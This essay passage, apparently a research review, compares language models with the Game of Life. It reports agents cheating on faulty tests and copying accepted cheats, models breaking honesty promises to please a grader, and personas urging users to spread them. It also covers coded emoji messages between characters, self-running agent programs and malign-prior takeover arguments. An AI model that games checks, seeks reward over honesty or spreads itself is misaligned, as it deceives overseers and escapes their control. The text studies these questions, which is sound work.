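He is most interested in what happens after the text ends. Somebody may post it online, and others may copy it into new prompts. If each copy of a feature produces more than one new copy on average, the feature will spread like a virus. Suppose that every text with the feature ends up in three later prompts. If the feature survives in 30 per cent of them, each copy produces 0.9 new ones, and a single original leads to about ten copies in all before the line dies out. If it survives in 40 per cent, each copy produces 1.2 new ones, and the 20th round has about 38 copies. The same threshold applies to a machine in Life that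 tries to copy itself through ash.

A feature that spreads between conversations is more like Greene's replicator than a glider, because a glider in Life moves without multiplying. But the feature depends on people or programs to carry the text from one conversation to the next, while a replicator in Life builds its own copies.

Variengien imagines a popular chatbot that reads the web and excerpts from other users' conversations. Features spread through it, and small changes make some of them better at spreading. At first the successful ones are those that last longest and that people most like to share. Later, hidden features improve the model's writing, record what persuades readers, and finally use the model's computation to search for better ways to persuade them. Nobody trains a model in this story, so the rule stays the same and only the patterns evolve, as in Life.

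He calls the scenario highly speculative and considers only the early stage quite likely, when features are selected for lasting and being shared. The later stages could fail because selection works too slowly or because ordinary text has too little room for hidden instructions. He supports the idea by pointing to the amount of computation involved. In 2021 GPT-3 was already generating 4.5 billion words a day. If the model read 100 tokens of context for each word, it processed 450 billion tokens a day, more than the 300 billion in its training set.

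One reader objected that almost any chain of causes and effects could count as a glider. The definition is that broad, but researchers could still measure whether each copy of a particular feature leads to more than one other copy.

### Personas that spread between users

In 2025 people began to report something resembling the early part of Variengien's scenario. Lopez (2025), in *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, looked through hundreds, perhaps thousands, of Reddit accounts whose owners believed they had "awakened" a chatbot. Many of the characters had the same unusual interests, especially spirals and recursion, and encouraged users to spread them.

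Lopez describes two kinds of text that help the characters spread. A "seed" is a short prompt meant to bring out a similar character in someone else's chatbot. Lopez tried a few, and about half worked, even on a newer model that users considered less prone to such behaviour. A "spore" is a longer text that stores information about one character and lets that character reappear in a new conversation. Users often moved characters from ChatGPT to other companies' models, in many cases at the character's suggestion. Some also posted long manifestos, hoping that future models would train on them.

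*The Rise of Parasitic AI* treats the character as the agent and the model as more of a substrate, apart from the model's role in selecting the character. This is nearly the same as janus's distinction, but Lopez's comparison is with parasites and their hosts, not with Life. A follow-up, *Persona Parasitology*, notes that most of this talk of parasites had only described the phenomenon, and examines what the parasite comparison would predict.

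The reports don't establish that each character produced more than one other character. Lopez found almost no cases before January 2025 and a sudden rise at the start of April, and thinks the most likely cause was an update to ChatGPT on 27 March. If an update made the same character appear separately for thousands of users, cases would rise suddenly without any copying. The seeds show that copying can happen, but nobody has counted how many characters began that way. The cases also come from people who chose to post about them.

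Some of the characters wrote to each other in rows of emojis and alchemical symbols that people cannot read. Lopez asked several models to translate one such message. Most of the translations shared some themes, such as not confining thought, but differed widely in detail, and one model found no meaning in it. If text like this carries hidden instructions, it seems to carry them badly, which is a little evidence against the later stages of Variengien's scenario for the models of that time.

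### Cheating that spreads between agents

Experiments can distinguish copying from a common cause. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so that every correct program failed it. The instructions prohibited code aimed at particular tests and allowed agents to stop and report a fault. Agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' work. Vaid attributes the results to social norms and does not mention gliders, but the design suits the comparison because the models' weights stayed fixed and only the text they were given changed.

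Seven per cent of the agents that worked alone cheated. The rate was 94 per cent among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, and 4 per cent among those that saw only honest work. In one of the experiments, Vaid found that every agent that cheated had written its own code, so the agents had picked up the method rather than the exact text. The spread also depended on what the text meant. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when a line was added to say that an audit had reversed the acceptance.

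Vaid then tested how long the habit lasted. When agents went on to a new problem in the same conversation, with an empty record, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again. The figure was 32 per cent for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent, a gap small enough to be chance. The habit mostly stayed within the conversation, as one would expect from Chalmers's account, and little of it passed through the notes.

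The largest experiment used networks of 256 agents, each of which saw six neighbours' previous work. Vaid placed one agent that always cheated and 64 honest ones in each network. The other 191 were free to do either. On one problem, cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round to 30 per cent three rounds later, or by about 40 per cent a round. This growth rate does not cleanly measure how many new cheats each cheat caused, because at most six agents in each network, about 3 per cent of the 191, could have seen the planted cheat in the first round. Most of the early cheating must have had another cause. In a separate experiment, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail. On the other problem used in the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

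Less controlled cases have the same weakness. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes agents that shared a library of mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to fool the automatic checker, the library stored the false proofs, and other agents came across them while looking for good techniques. In another incident, agents exchanged exploits on a message board. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* calls this memetic spread but says its strength is unclear, because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

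Vaid also changed the model while keeping the text much the same. After seeing one accepted cheat, 96 per cent of agents running on one OpenAI model cheated, as did 86 per cent on a second and 58 per cent on a third. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never cheated. A behaviour that spreads easily through text under one language model may therefore stop at once under another, whereas a glider behaves the same on every Life grid because Life has only one rule.

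## Where does the comparison with language models break down?

Vaid's agents behaved differently under different models because training had given each model its own way of continuing text. Nobody trained Life's rule, and its 18 entries contain nothing about chess or cheating. Life shows that patterns can have goals when the rule that runs them has none, and that a pattern's goal is no evidence that the rule has the same goal. Life differs from language models in other ways too, but a difference weakens the comparison only if it makes one of these claims doubtful for language models.

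### The model holds most of what its characters know

Life's rule table fits into 18 bits, while GPT-3's 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, fill 2.8 trillion bits at 16 bits each. This difference affects where a pattern's abilities come from. A chess machine in Life must contain its entire program in its own cells, but a chess player in a story may consist of a few words, such as "the grandmaster considered her reply", because the model supplies the knowledge of chess. janus cautions that in a language model, unlike in physics, one can't simply assume that knowledge belongs only to the configuration.

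An experimenter can give the chess player in Life a new goal by changing its cells, without changing the rule. Changing the prompt can likewise change the goal of a character that a language model plays, but Vaid's comparison of models suggests that changing the model can change it too.

This difference doesn't affect the claim that characters can have goals, because they can have them whether or not the model does. But it makes it much harder to be sure that the model itself has none, so calling a language model "goal-free" is a hypothesis. Anyone can read the 18 entries in Life's rule table and see that none of them describes a target. Nobody can do that with 175 billion parameters, and a model with enough capacity for the goals of thousands of characters could also have one of its own.

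### A network that learned Life's rule

In *LifeGPT*, Berkovich and Buehler (2024) trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict Life from examples on a 32-by-32 grid with opposite edges joined. Each example was a line of text that listed the 1,024 cells of a random grid as digits, followed by those of the next step. Nothing in the text indicated that the digits formed a square, so the network had to learn that a cell's next state depends on the digits 1, 31, 32 and 33 places away on either side.

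LifeGPT learned to predict grids from 10,000 examples, out of about 10^308 possible grids. After about 20 passes through the examples, it got at least 99.9 per cent of the cells right. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026), which reviews this line of work, reports that LifeGPT predicted 109 of 110 new grids perfectly.

When Berkovich and Buehler trained the network only on grids that were about half full, its accuracy fell below 80 per cent on some grids with 10 to 30 per cent of their cells on. A network trained on grids of every density did well on nearly all of them. They suggest that the first network had seen too few births, since a birth needs exactly three live neighbours. That explanation looks doubtful, because births make up 11 per cent of cells when half the grid is on and 12 per cent when a fifth of it is. A shortage of live cells that die with fewer than two live neighbours is a better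 candidate, because they make up only 2 per cent of cells on the half-full grid but 10 per cent on the sparser one.

Berkovich and Buehler then fed the network's output back in as its next input, which is also how a language model generates text. In three of the ten test runs, the predicted grid eventually diverged from the true one. The R-pentomino run went wrong at the fifth grid, where the network mispredicted a single cell, and the error grew from there. The glider run went wrong because of two mispredicted cells.

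Such errors add up quickly. If a network gets 99.99 per cent of cells right and its errors are independent, it will predict a whole grid correctly nine times in ten, but it has only about a 1 in 130 billion chance of getting through 250 steps without a mistake. Rendell's universal machine needs 116 million steps to double a short string. To have an even chance of running it that long without a mistake, a learned rule could make no more than one error in about 27 quadrillion predictions.

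LifeGPT's mistakes mostly came on nearly empty grids with a small cluster of live cells close to an edge. Life's rule treats a glider the same way wherever it is, but LifeGPT's learned rule did not. A learned rule can therefore favour some patterns or places over others without anyone intending it. A glider that LifeGPT runs correctly for 100 steps is still as much a glider as one in Life. A bias like this also isn't a goal, and nothing in the results suggests that the errors pushed the grid towards any particular outcome.

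A successor, *AutomataGPT* (Berkovich, David and Buehler, 2025), comes closer to a language model because it is a single transformer trained on many different cellular automata. *The Geometry of Logic* puts the number of rules at 100 and the accuracy of next-step predictions at 98.5 per cent, even under rules absent from the training data. One set of parameters can thus approximate many update rules, much as a language model can continue a legal contract by one set of conventions and a fairy tale by another.

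### Predicting from partial evidence

In Life, the current grid determines every later grid, so predicting what happens next doesn't require knowing how the grid came about. A text gives only part of the situation it describes, so a language model's best prediction can depend on details that would be irrelevant in Life, such as how the situation arose.

A language model predicting the next move in a recorded chess game should use the earlier moves as evidence of the player's skill. Suppose strong players in the training data find the best move 80 per cent of the time and weak players 40 per cent. If White has found the best move five times in a row, the evidence favours a strong player by 2^5, or 32 to 1. If White reached the same position through a string of blunders, the model should predict a worse next move. The chess machine in Life would make the same move in both games, provided its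 cells were the same.

To predict well, a language model has to represent things that its text never states, including how skilled a character is and what the character wants. Life's rule table represents neither, so the model is a less neutral rule than Life's. But representing a goal is different from having one, just as a detective can work out what a thief wants without wanting it. This difference between the model and Life mainly affects how to study characters. One run of a Life grid is enough because the grid always unfolds the same way, while a character whose aims the prompt leaves open may need hundreds of runs.

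### Predictors and simulators

Running Life to step 1,000 requires computing every earlier step, but a language model can predict the end of a document without simulating the events that led somebody to write it. Yudkowsky (2023) concludes in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that "simulator" is the wrong word for such models.

One of Yudkowsky's examples is a web page that lists numbers together with their prime factors, such as 8,051, 83, 97. The writer picked 83 and 97 and multiplied them. A model reading from left to right sees 8,051 first, so it has to factor the number to predict what follows. It can't retrace the writer's steps, because the writer started with the factors the model is trying to predict. Similarly, predicting the results section of a scientific paper means predicting how the experiment came out. People also spend hours polishing text that the model must predict in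 one pass per token. Yudkowsky argues that predicting text is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if networks solved it by thinking as humans do.

Some readers accepted Yudkowsky's examples but rejected his conclusion. One pointed out that the examples describe the task a network is trained on, while the title makes a claim about what the trained network is. Another objected to comparing near-perfect prediction of text with ordinary human performance, since the human brain also has tasks it will never do perfectly, such as predicting the next signals from the eye. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* similarly argues that at the level where a language model is a next-token predictor, a person is a predictor of the next sensation. These replies seem right about the title, but they don't refute Yudkowsky's main argument that a model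 trained on human writing need not stop improving when it reaches human ability.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, made a related objection in a review of janus's essay. He thinks a simulator should predict a system by working out how it changes from moment to moment and applying that repeatedly. But when a language model answers a difficult geography question, it is probably solving the problem directly. Habryka compares this with actors, who may work out an answer using their own knowledge and then put it in the character's words.

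Defenders of the essay replied that it describes how the text develops from token to token and makes almost no claim about how the network produces each token. One of them compared language models to GraphCast, a Google DeepMind system that forecasts the weather from learned regularities instead of calculating the physics of each small block of air.

Habryka answered that "simulator" then covers nearly any system that works in repeated steps, including AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and other board games. A defender replied that AlphaZero cannot take over one of Magnus Carlsen's games after 20 moves and continue in his style. AlphaZero is trained to make strong moves rather than to match what a particular player would do, as a text predictor is. Habryka also complained that readers had drawn false conclusions from the essay, such as that language models could never outperform people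 because they only simulate them.

Experiments with Life show why the details inside the network matter. Berkovich and Buehler describe earlier work in which Springer and Kenyon trained networks to predict Life several steps ahead at once. For three steps or more, fewer than half of the networks learned the task, even when they were much larger than necessary. No general shortcut for predicting Life is known, so a network that predicts several steps ahead has to fit all the intermediate work into its own layers.

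The comparison with Life needs only the defenders' modest reading, which is that one function can continue many characters with different aims. Language models plainly do this. But Habryka's objection is a reason not to infer that the characters are the only things in the system that could have goals. On a Life grid, all of a machine's computing happens in visible cells, whereas a language model does a great deal of computing between tokens, and some of it may not belong to any character.

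### Does prediction reward an aim?

janus argued that pre-training does not reward a model for steering a text, and the formula for the penalty shows why. For a document with tokens x₁ to xₙ, it is

−log p(x₁) − log p(x₂ | x₁) − … − log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Every x in this formula comes from the document. Suppose that at some point in a story, half of the similar stories in the training data repeat a phrase and half move on to something new. A model that gives each option a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 1 bit. A model might instead give repetition a probability of 0.9 to steer the story towards it, since repetition would be easier to predict. Its average loss would then be 1.74 bits, and its later loss would be no lower, because the story continues as its author wrote it.

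janus contrasts this with a generative adversarial network, where one network makes pictures and another tries to tell them from real ones. The first network is judged on pictures of its own making, so it can do better by avoiding difficult subjects. One that drew anime characters always posed them with their hands out of sight, because hands are hard to draw.

Pre-training does reward a model for anticipating the future of a text. When a transformer predicts a token, it can use intermediate results from earlier positions, and training adjusts those earlier computations to help later predictions. A model reading a murder mystery might start working out who the killer is long before it has to predict the name. One of Habryka's readers raised this as an objection to his description of pre-training as short-sighted, and janus mentions it in a footnote. It complicates that description, but pre-training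 still doesn't reward steering, because the model is preparing for later words that it cannot change.

A trained network could acquire an aim anyway. Training depends only on a network's predictions, and many different networks would make nearly the same ones. A network could predict accurately except on one token in a million, where it pursues some aim of its own and gives the correct word a probability of 1 per cent instead of 50. That would add 5.6 bits to the penalty on that token, or 0.0000056 bits per token on average, which would have almost no effect on training. This shows that pre-training might fail to remove an aim, which is much weaker than showing that it would produce one.

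*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes two well-known cases of networks learning something other than what their designers intended. A game-playing agent learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin that earned its reward, and a network meant to detect pneumonia learned to recognize which hospital had taken the X-ray. Only the agent was trained on the results of its own actions, and only it ended up with something like a misplaced goal. It is therefore reasonable to assume by default that a model trained only on prediction is goal-free. This assumption is weaker than the same claim about Life's rule, because it rests on an argument about how the model was trained, whereas we can inspect Life's rule directly.

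### Training on the model's own answers

The main part of that argument doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, because a grader scores text the model itself wrote. Training therefore rewards the model for choosing early words that lead to better later ones.

Nothing that happens on a Life grid can alter the 18 entries in Life's rule table. In a language model, reinforcement learning uses the text a character produces to update the model's parameters, so whatever helped that character score well becomes part of the rule that produces later characters. We would not expect Life's rule to stay neutral either if gliders that reached a target could change the table in favour of gliders.

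*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) follows this process with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, it reads

change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / average of w

where z is 1 if an answer has the trait and 0 if it doesn't, w is the weight that the answer carries into the next round, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive when answers with the trait tend to have higher weights. Take ten answers, five of them polite. Four polite answers and two others are correct, and each correct answer counts double in the next round. The polite answers then have a total weight of 9 out of 16, so politeness rises from 50 to 56 per cent although the grader ignored it. The equation gives the same increase, 0.1/1.6.

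In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, researchers trained small language models with a reward that depended only on a hidden measure of quality. They added a trait that had no effect on the reward and varied its correlation with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative. A trait that appeared in no answer could not spread, however useful it might have been. Reinforcement learning can therefore turn a behavior into a habit even though nobody chose to reward it, but only if the model already does it occasionally.

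Højmark and colleagues looked for a habit that would count as a goal. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is hard to observe because a model with the goal of helping the user behaves the same as one with the goal of pleasing the grader whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. To tell them apart, the team changed the model's beliefs. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents said that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style its documents said the grader prefers, the model is acting on its beliefs about the grader's preferences rather than the users'.

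The team contrasted two authorities because telling a model about only one gave misleading results. In an early trial, the team told a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership that European Union law favoured a certain style. The model inferred that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and adopted the style. To check the method of contrasting authorities, the team trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please.

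They then applied it to checkpoints (saved stages) from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had promised its supervisor to be honest but could finish its coding task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often the model broke it.

| Stage of training | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty |
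|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Compared with the second set of documents, the first set roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early stage and multiplied them by about 68 at the late stage. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to follow the grader also grew, while its choices between other authorities, such as users and EU law, changed comparatively little. This suggests that the later model was not simply more responsive to any document. In a separate experiment with gpt-oss-120b, training the model to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

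These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can give a model something like an aim, at least on coding tasks, but they don't show that it always will. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways for this failed replication to overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that the amount and kind of training matter.

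Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition for finding out which training pressures make a trait more common. It quantifies these pressures so that researchers can test arguments that have mostly been verbal. The team checked it on different training set-ups and models. The variety of the training tasks might be one such pressure. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and supports this with a toy model in which enough variety allows reward-seeking to prevail even when it is very rare at the start.

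A simple calculation shows why variety might have this effect. Suppose each success multiplies the weight of the strategy behind it by 1.01. After 1,000 successes on one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task and a general strategy of pleasing the grader have both grown about 21,000-fold. If the 1,000 successes are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, each trick grows only 2.7-fold, while the general strategy still grows 21,000-fold. The general strategy can overtake the tricks even if its weight started out thousands of times smaller. But sincerely trying to do what the user wants is also a general strategy, and it gains as much from variety. Pleasing the grader gains more only on tasks where the grader rewards something the user would not want.

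### One character, many, or something behind them?

It is still unclear whether the aim in Højmark and colleagues' experiment belongs to the Assistant character or to the model itself, where it would underlie every character the model plays. If it belongs to the Assistant, the model might still resemble Life's rule, but it would now run a particular pattern by default.

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic favour a "persona selection model", in which a language model learns to simulate many characters in pre-training, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. If the Assistant cheats on coding problems and training rewards it, the most likely explanation is that the Assistant is the sort of character who cheats, and such a character may well behave badly elsewhere. This fits findings cited by Højmark and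 colleagues that models which learned to cheat on tests also misbehaved on unrelated prompts. It also explains why asking for the cheating during training reduces this other misbehaviour, since an obedient character would cheat if asked.

Marks and colleagues leave open how much the account covers. On one view, the model is like an operating system and has no aims beyond those of the characters it runs. On the opposite view, the model is something alien that has its own aims and wears the Assistant as a mask.

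In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of several open models as they played a wide range of characters, then found the direction along which the characters differed most. This direction tracked how close a model was to its usual Assistant character. When the researchers pushed the activity away from the Assistant's end, the models became more willing to identify as somebody else, and a strong push often produced mystical, theatrical prose. The direction already existed before post-training, when it was associated with helpful human types such as consultants and coaches, as one would expect if post-training selects a character the model can already play. But the models didn't always stay close to the Assistant. Emotional conversations and questions about the model's own nature tended to move them away from it, though the researchers could prevent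 this by keeping the activity within a set range.

Training can also give the same network very different characters. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) ran reinforcement learning 60 times on one small model, Qwen3.5-2B. The model answered questions, mostly about itself, and rated each answer from 0 to 9, and the rating served as the reward. Every run started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, but the resulting characters were noticeably different. One identified as the Guardian Angel of China, and others declared their love for the universe or produced strings of hyphenated nonsense. Each was largely consistent across questions. Zhong calls the study a toy project, and many of the trained models answered "yes" to almost any question, which makes their claims to be conscious hard to interpret.

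Life has no default character. An empty grid stays empty until someone chooses a pattern to put on it. A post-trained language model answers as the Assistant even when given a question with no character specified, so its parameters now contain part of what the prompt would have to specify in a purely predictive model. It therefore makes more sense to ask what a post-trained model is disposed to do, without mentioning a character, than to ask the same of Life's rule.

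How deep a model's character goes may depend on its training. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma oneself. Training on cases that closely resembled the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits. The persona account easily explains why the advice training worked, since good advice is evidence of good character. It explains the second result less well, because good behaviour in the test cases should be evidence of good character too. Apparently a model can learn how to act in one kind of situation without its character changing much.

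Critics suspect that talk of simulated characters explains very little. One reader complained that janus's essay explains why GPT-4 said something with "because it was simulating someone who was saying that thing". The complaint is fair when people choose the character after seeing the answer. Dennett's test for patterns suggests describing the character first, then checking whether the description predicts behaviour in new situations more briefly than a list of separate habits. The persona account passes this test when cheating on code predicts misbehaviour elsewhere, and does worse when training changes behaviour only in the cases it covers.

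A harder problem for the comparison is that a consideration can affect a language model's output without appearing in its text, whereas a machine on a Life grid would have to use visible cells to keep track of anything. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's findings on two of its models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity detected signs of awareness of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward during training.

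That still does not prove that something lies behind the Assistant. A novelist may keep a character's private thoughts in mind without writing them down, and a model could represent the Assistant's unspoken interest in the grader in the same way. To distinguish the two possibilities, one could repeat Højmark and colleagues' experiment while the model plays other characters, such as a rebellious student or a medieval monk. The preference for the grader probably belongs to the Assistant if it disappears, but we should attribute it to the model if it remains in every character, including those with no reason to care about a grader.

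## What follows for the safety of predictors that simulate agents?

Suppose that experiment showed that the preference for the grader belonged to the Assistant, and that the model itself, like Life's rule, had no goals. The model could still be dangerous to use. A chess machine on a Life grid can't affect anything outside the grid unless somebody looks at the cells and acts on what they see, but people build language models in order to act on their output.

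### When the text does something

In *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), the blogger Veedrac tells a story about a text predictor that ought to be harmless. It has no wants or memory, and each run of the network is equivalent to about ten seconds of human thought. Its user asks for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model's first answer is to buy them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model outputs a short program. The program prompts the same model for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs whatever code it returns.

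The model can write this without having a goal of making paperclips. The prompt describes a smart and helpful language model, and a character like that would know that language models can write code. The model has no information about which command starts it, so it generates a plausible one.

The user reads the program and decides not to run it, so nothing happens. Veedrac then imagines what might have happened if the user had run it. The program might have crashed or placed a lot of unwanted orders. But one call to the model might have produced code that passed the remaining time to later calls, and another might have added a shared database of results. After enough of these additions, the programs could have become an organized system that improved itself to get more paperclips.

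Rendell's Turing machine, built in Life, stores memory on its tape even though Life's update rule keeps no record of earlier steps. A program can give a model the same kind of memory by saving the model's output and feeding it back in. A plan can then continue for days even though each run of the model takes only a moment.

Veedrac concludes that the danger comes from how good the model is at finding effective answers, because agents are an effective way of getting things done. A critical comment objects that the essay presents an intuition as an argument. The objection is fair for the later stages of the story, which need many things to go right. If ten such steps each have an even chance of happening, the whole sequence has about one chance in a thousand. The early stage needs much less, because people now routinely connect models to tools that run the code the models write, and often nobody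 reads the code first.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

Predicting what a Life grid will do doesn't affect the grid unless the prediction is written onto it, but predictions about people can change what people do. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical model that predicts share prices for investors who trade on its predictions. If the model predicts a fall, the investors sell, and the price falls.

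When a prediction can affect its own outcome, more than one prediction can be accurate. Suppose a bank has a 10 per cent chance of failing this year if its customers stay calm. If a trusted model puts the chance above 50 per cent, customers rush to withdraw their money and the chance of failure rises to 99 per cent. Forecasts of 10 per cent and 99 per cent would both be accurate. Each is a fixed point, a prediction that remains correct after people have reacted to it.

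The penalty used in pre-training averages 0.47 bits for the forecast of 10 per cent and only 0.08 for the forecast of 99 per cent, because a nearly certain outcome is easier to predict. A model that chose its forecast to minimize its own penalty would therefore forecast 99 per cent and ruin the bank, even if it had no aim of harming it. Hubinger and colleagues point out that living people are harder to predict than dead ones, and they worry that such a model would push the world towards whatever is most predictable.

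It is unclear whether a trained predictor would choose its forecasts in this way. Pre-training doesn't reward doing so, since the documents already exist when the model predicts them. But for the same reason, pre-training includes no cases where the model's predictions could change the outcome, so the model isn't trained to ignore its influence either.

One remedy is to ask about a world in which nobody reads the forecast. The bank's regulators could commit to discarding the forecast unread whenever a random number generator gives a certain result, then ask the model what will happen in that case. The answer should be 10 per cent. This works less well if other models predict what the first model would have said and people read those predictions instead. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove every such loop, and would rather ask about worlds without powerful AI systems.

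### When agents appear in the predictor's hypotheses

Another argument concerns agents that nobody asked the predictor to simulate. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made it in a 2016 blog post, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) adds examples and replies to objections. The argument is about Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every possible computer program. No computer can run it exactly, but theorists use it to study prediction without limits on computing power.

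The method gives each program a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, where n is its length in bits. It discards every program whose output doesn't match the data so far, then predicts the next bit by combining the remaining programs' predictions according to their weights.

| Program | Length | Weight | Next bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 |
| B | 12 bits | 1/4,096 | 1 |
| C | 13 bits | 1/8,192 | 1 |

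A's weight is 8/8,192, while B and C together have 3/8,192. The method therefore gives 0 a probability of 8/11, or about 73 per cent.

A program's running time has no effect on its weight, so a short program can have a large influence even if it simulates a whole universe for billions of years. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Some short programs simulate a simple universe in which agents evolve, and output the state of some part of it.
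2. The agents discover that their universe has simple laws. They realize that somebody elsewhere may be using Solomonoff induction to make decisions, and that their own universe may be among the programs it considers.
3. They take control of the parts of their universe that a short program would be most likely to read, and make them match the data that this person sees. Their program therefore keeps its weight.
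4. When an important decision comes up, they change the output to get the decision they want.

The agents' influence depends on the length of their program compared with its rivals. Suppose the shortest ordinary program that predicts a camera's readings is 1,000 bits long, and many of those bits are needed to pick out that camera from everything else in our universe. If the agents' program is also 1,000 bits long, the two have equal weight. If it were 10 bits shorter, it would have 1,024 times the weight of the ordinary program, and if it were 10 bits longer, it would have 1/1,024 of the ordinary program's weight.

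The shortest program that predicts a camera's output could work by simulating another universe. Xu illustrates the idea with an invented programming language in which one must type every letter and digit ten times, except inside quotation marks. A program of 100 letters would take 1,000 characters. But the language also has a command, "exec", that runs quoted text as ordinary Python code. Using it takes 40 characters for the command, four for the brackets and quotation marks, and 100 for the program, or 144 in all. Nearly all the shortest programs therefore use "exec", and lose any safety features of the invented language.

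Christiano's examples include a cellular automaton in which somebody reads one cell at regular intervals. Xu uses Life to estimate how short the agents' program could be. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have written Life's rule in six bytes. Xu allows eight more bytes for a starting pattern in an eight-by-eight square and two to specify which cell to read and how often, for a total of 16 bytes, or 128 bits.

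The eight bytes for the starting pattern are a guess, and known results about Life give it little support. Even the self-copying machines built so far are vastly larger. A short program could instead fill an enormous grid with random-looking cells, but then the agents would have to survive in ash. However, the argument would work with any simple universe that has suitable agents, and Xu's full range for the length is 10 to 1,000 bytes.

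Xu also thinks the agents can gain weight by targeting only the cases they care about. They could target only people whose version of the method favours the agents' universe, perhaps between one in a million and one in a billion, and only the one decision in a thousand that matters. Together these choices would multiply their weight in those cases by between 10^9 and 10^12, equivalent to shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits. These numbers are Xu's rough guesses.

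### Would the agents succeed?

One objection is that a program that predicts well for a million bits and then misbehaves must be longer than one that just predicts well. Xu replies that the program contains the laws of a universe, and the change in behaviour comes from the plans of agents in that universe, so the program needs no instruction to misbehave. This reply is sound. Similarly, a chess player can exist in Life even though none of the rule's 18 entries is about chess.

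The agents would have more trouble finding out which cells somebody is reading. Reading a cell in Life doesn't change the grid, so no pattern could detect it. Xu suggests that the agents could work out which cells are simplest to specify and send their message through many of them at once, which might work, although they would never learn whether it had.

A reviewer of Xu's essay points out that Solomonoff induction, given enough data, is guaranteed to predict as well as the best program in any world that a computer could simulate. In a simplified version of the argument, a suitable way of writing programs makes all the weights add up to at most 1, and an ordinary program of 1,000 bits has a weight of 2^-1,000. Each time the weighted vote gets a bit wrong, the method discards the programs that were wrong, which hold at least half of the remaining weight. After n errors, at most 2^-n is left.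 If the ordinary program is always right, its weight is never discarded, so n can't exceed 1,000. The agents can therefore cause at most 1,000 errors, however long the data continue.

A commenter replying to the review notes that a single error may be enough if it concerns a decision that nobody can check or reverse, but thinks the problem is unlikely to be very important in realistic cases. The guarantee also fails when the data depend on the predictions, as they do for the bank, because no computer could simulate a world that contains Solomonoff induction.

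*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) raises a more serious difficulty. The agents run inside an ordinary program, so they can't compute Solomonoff induction or simulate anybody who uses it. They can study only practical approximations, which have to favour fast programs. A program that simulates a universe until it produces agents is too slow to be practical, so these approximations would give it very little weight.

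One method of this kind, the speed prior, adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length. It would add about 199 bits for a program that runs for 10^60 steps, far more than the 30 to 40 bits the agents gained by choosing their targets. The penalty would also be large for an ordinary program that simulated our whole universe, but not for one that used shortcuts to predict the camera.

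A reader of the 2024 essay answered that people can influence a process without simulating it. One of ten experts advising a government can guess how it decides whom to trust without building a copy of it. A predictor might likewise reason about agents in other universes without running those universes. Hubinger and colleagues describe a version of the problem in which a very capable model infers that its data may come from a simulation, and so predicts whatever the people running the simulation would do next. They think this would depend on what the model's predictions are about. For a model that predicts what one physical camera will show, the output of simulated cameras is irrelevant.

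The case for malign priors is entirely theoretical. It is a much weaker reason to worry about current models than the fact that people run the code and act on the forecasts that these models produce.

### Choosing what to predict

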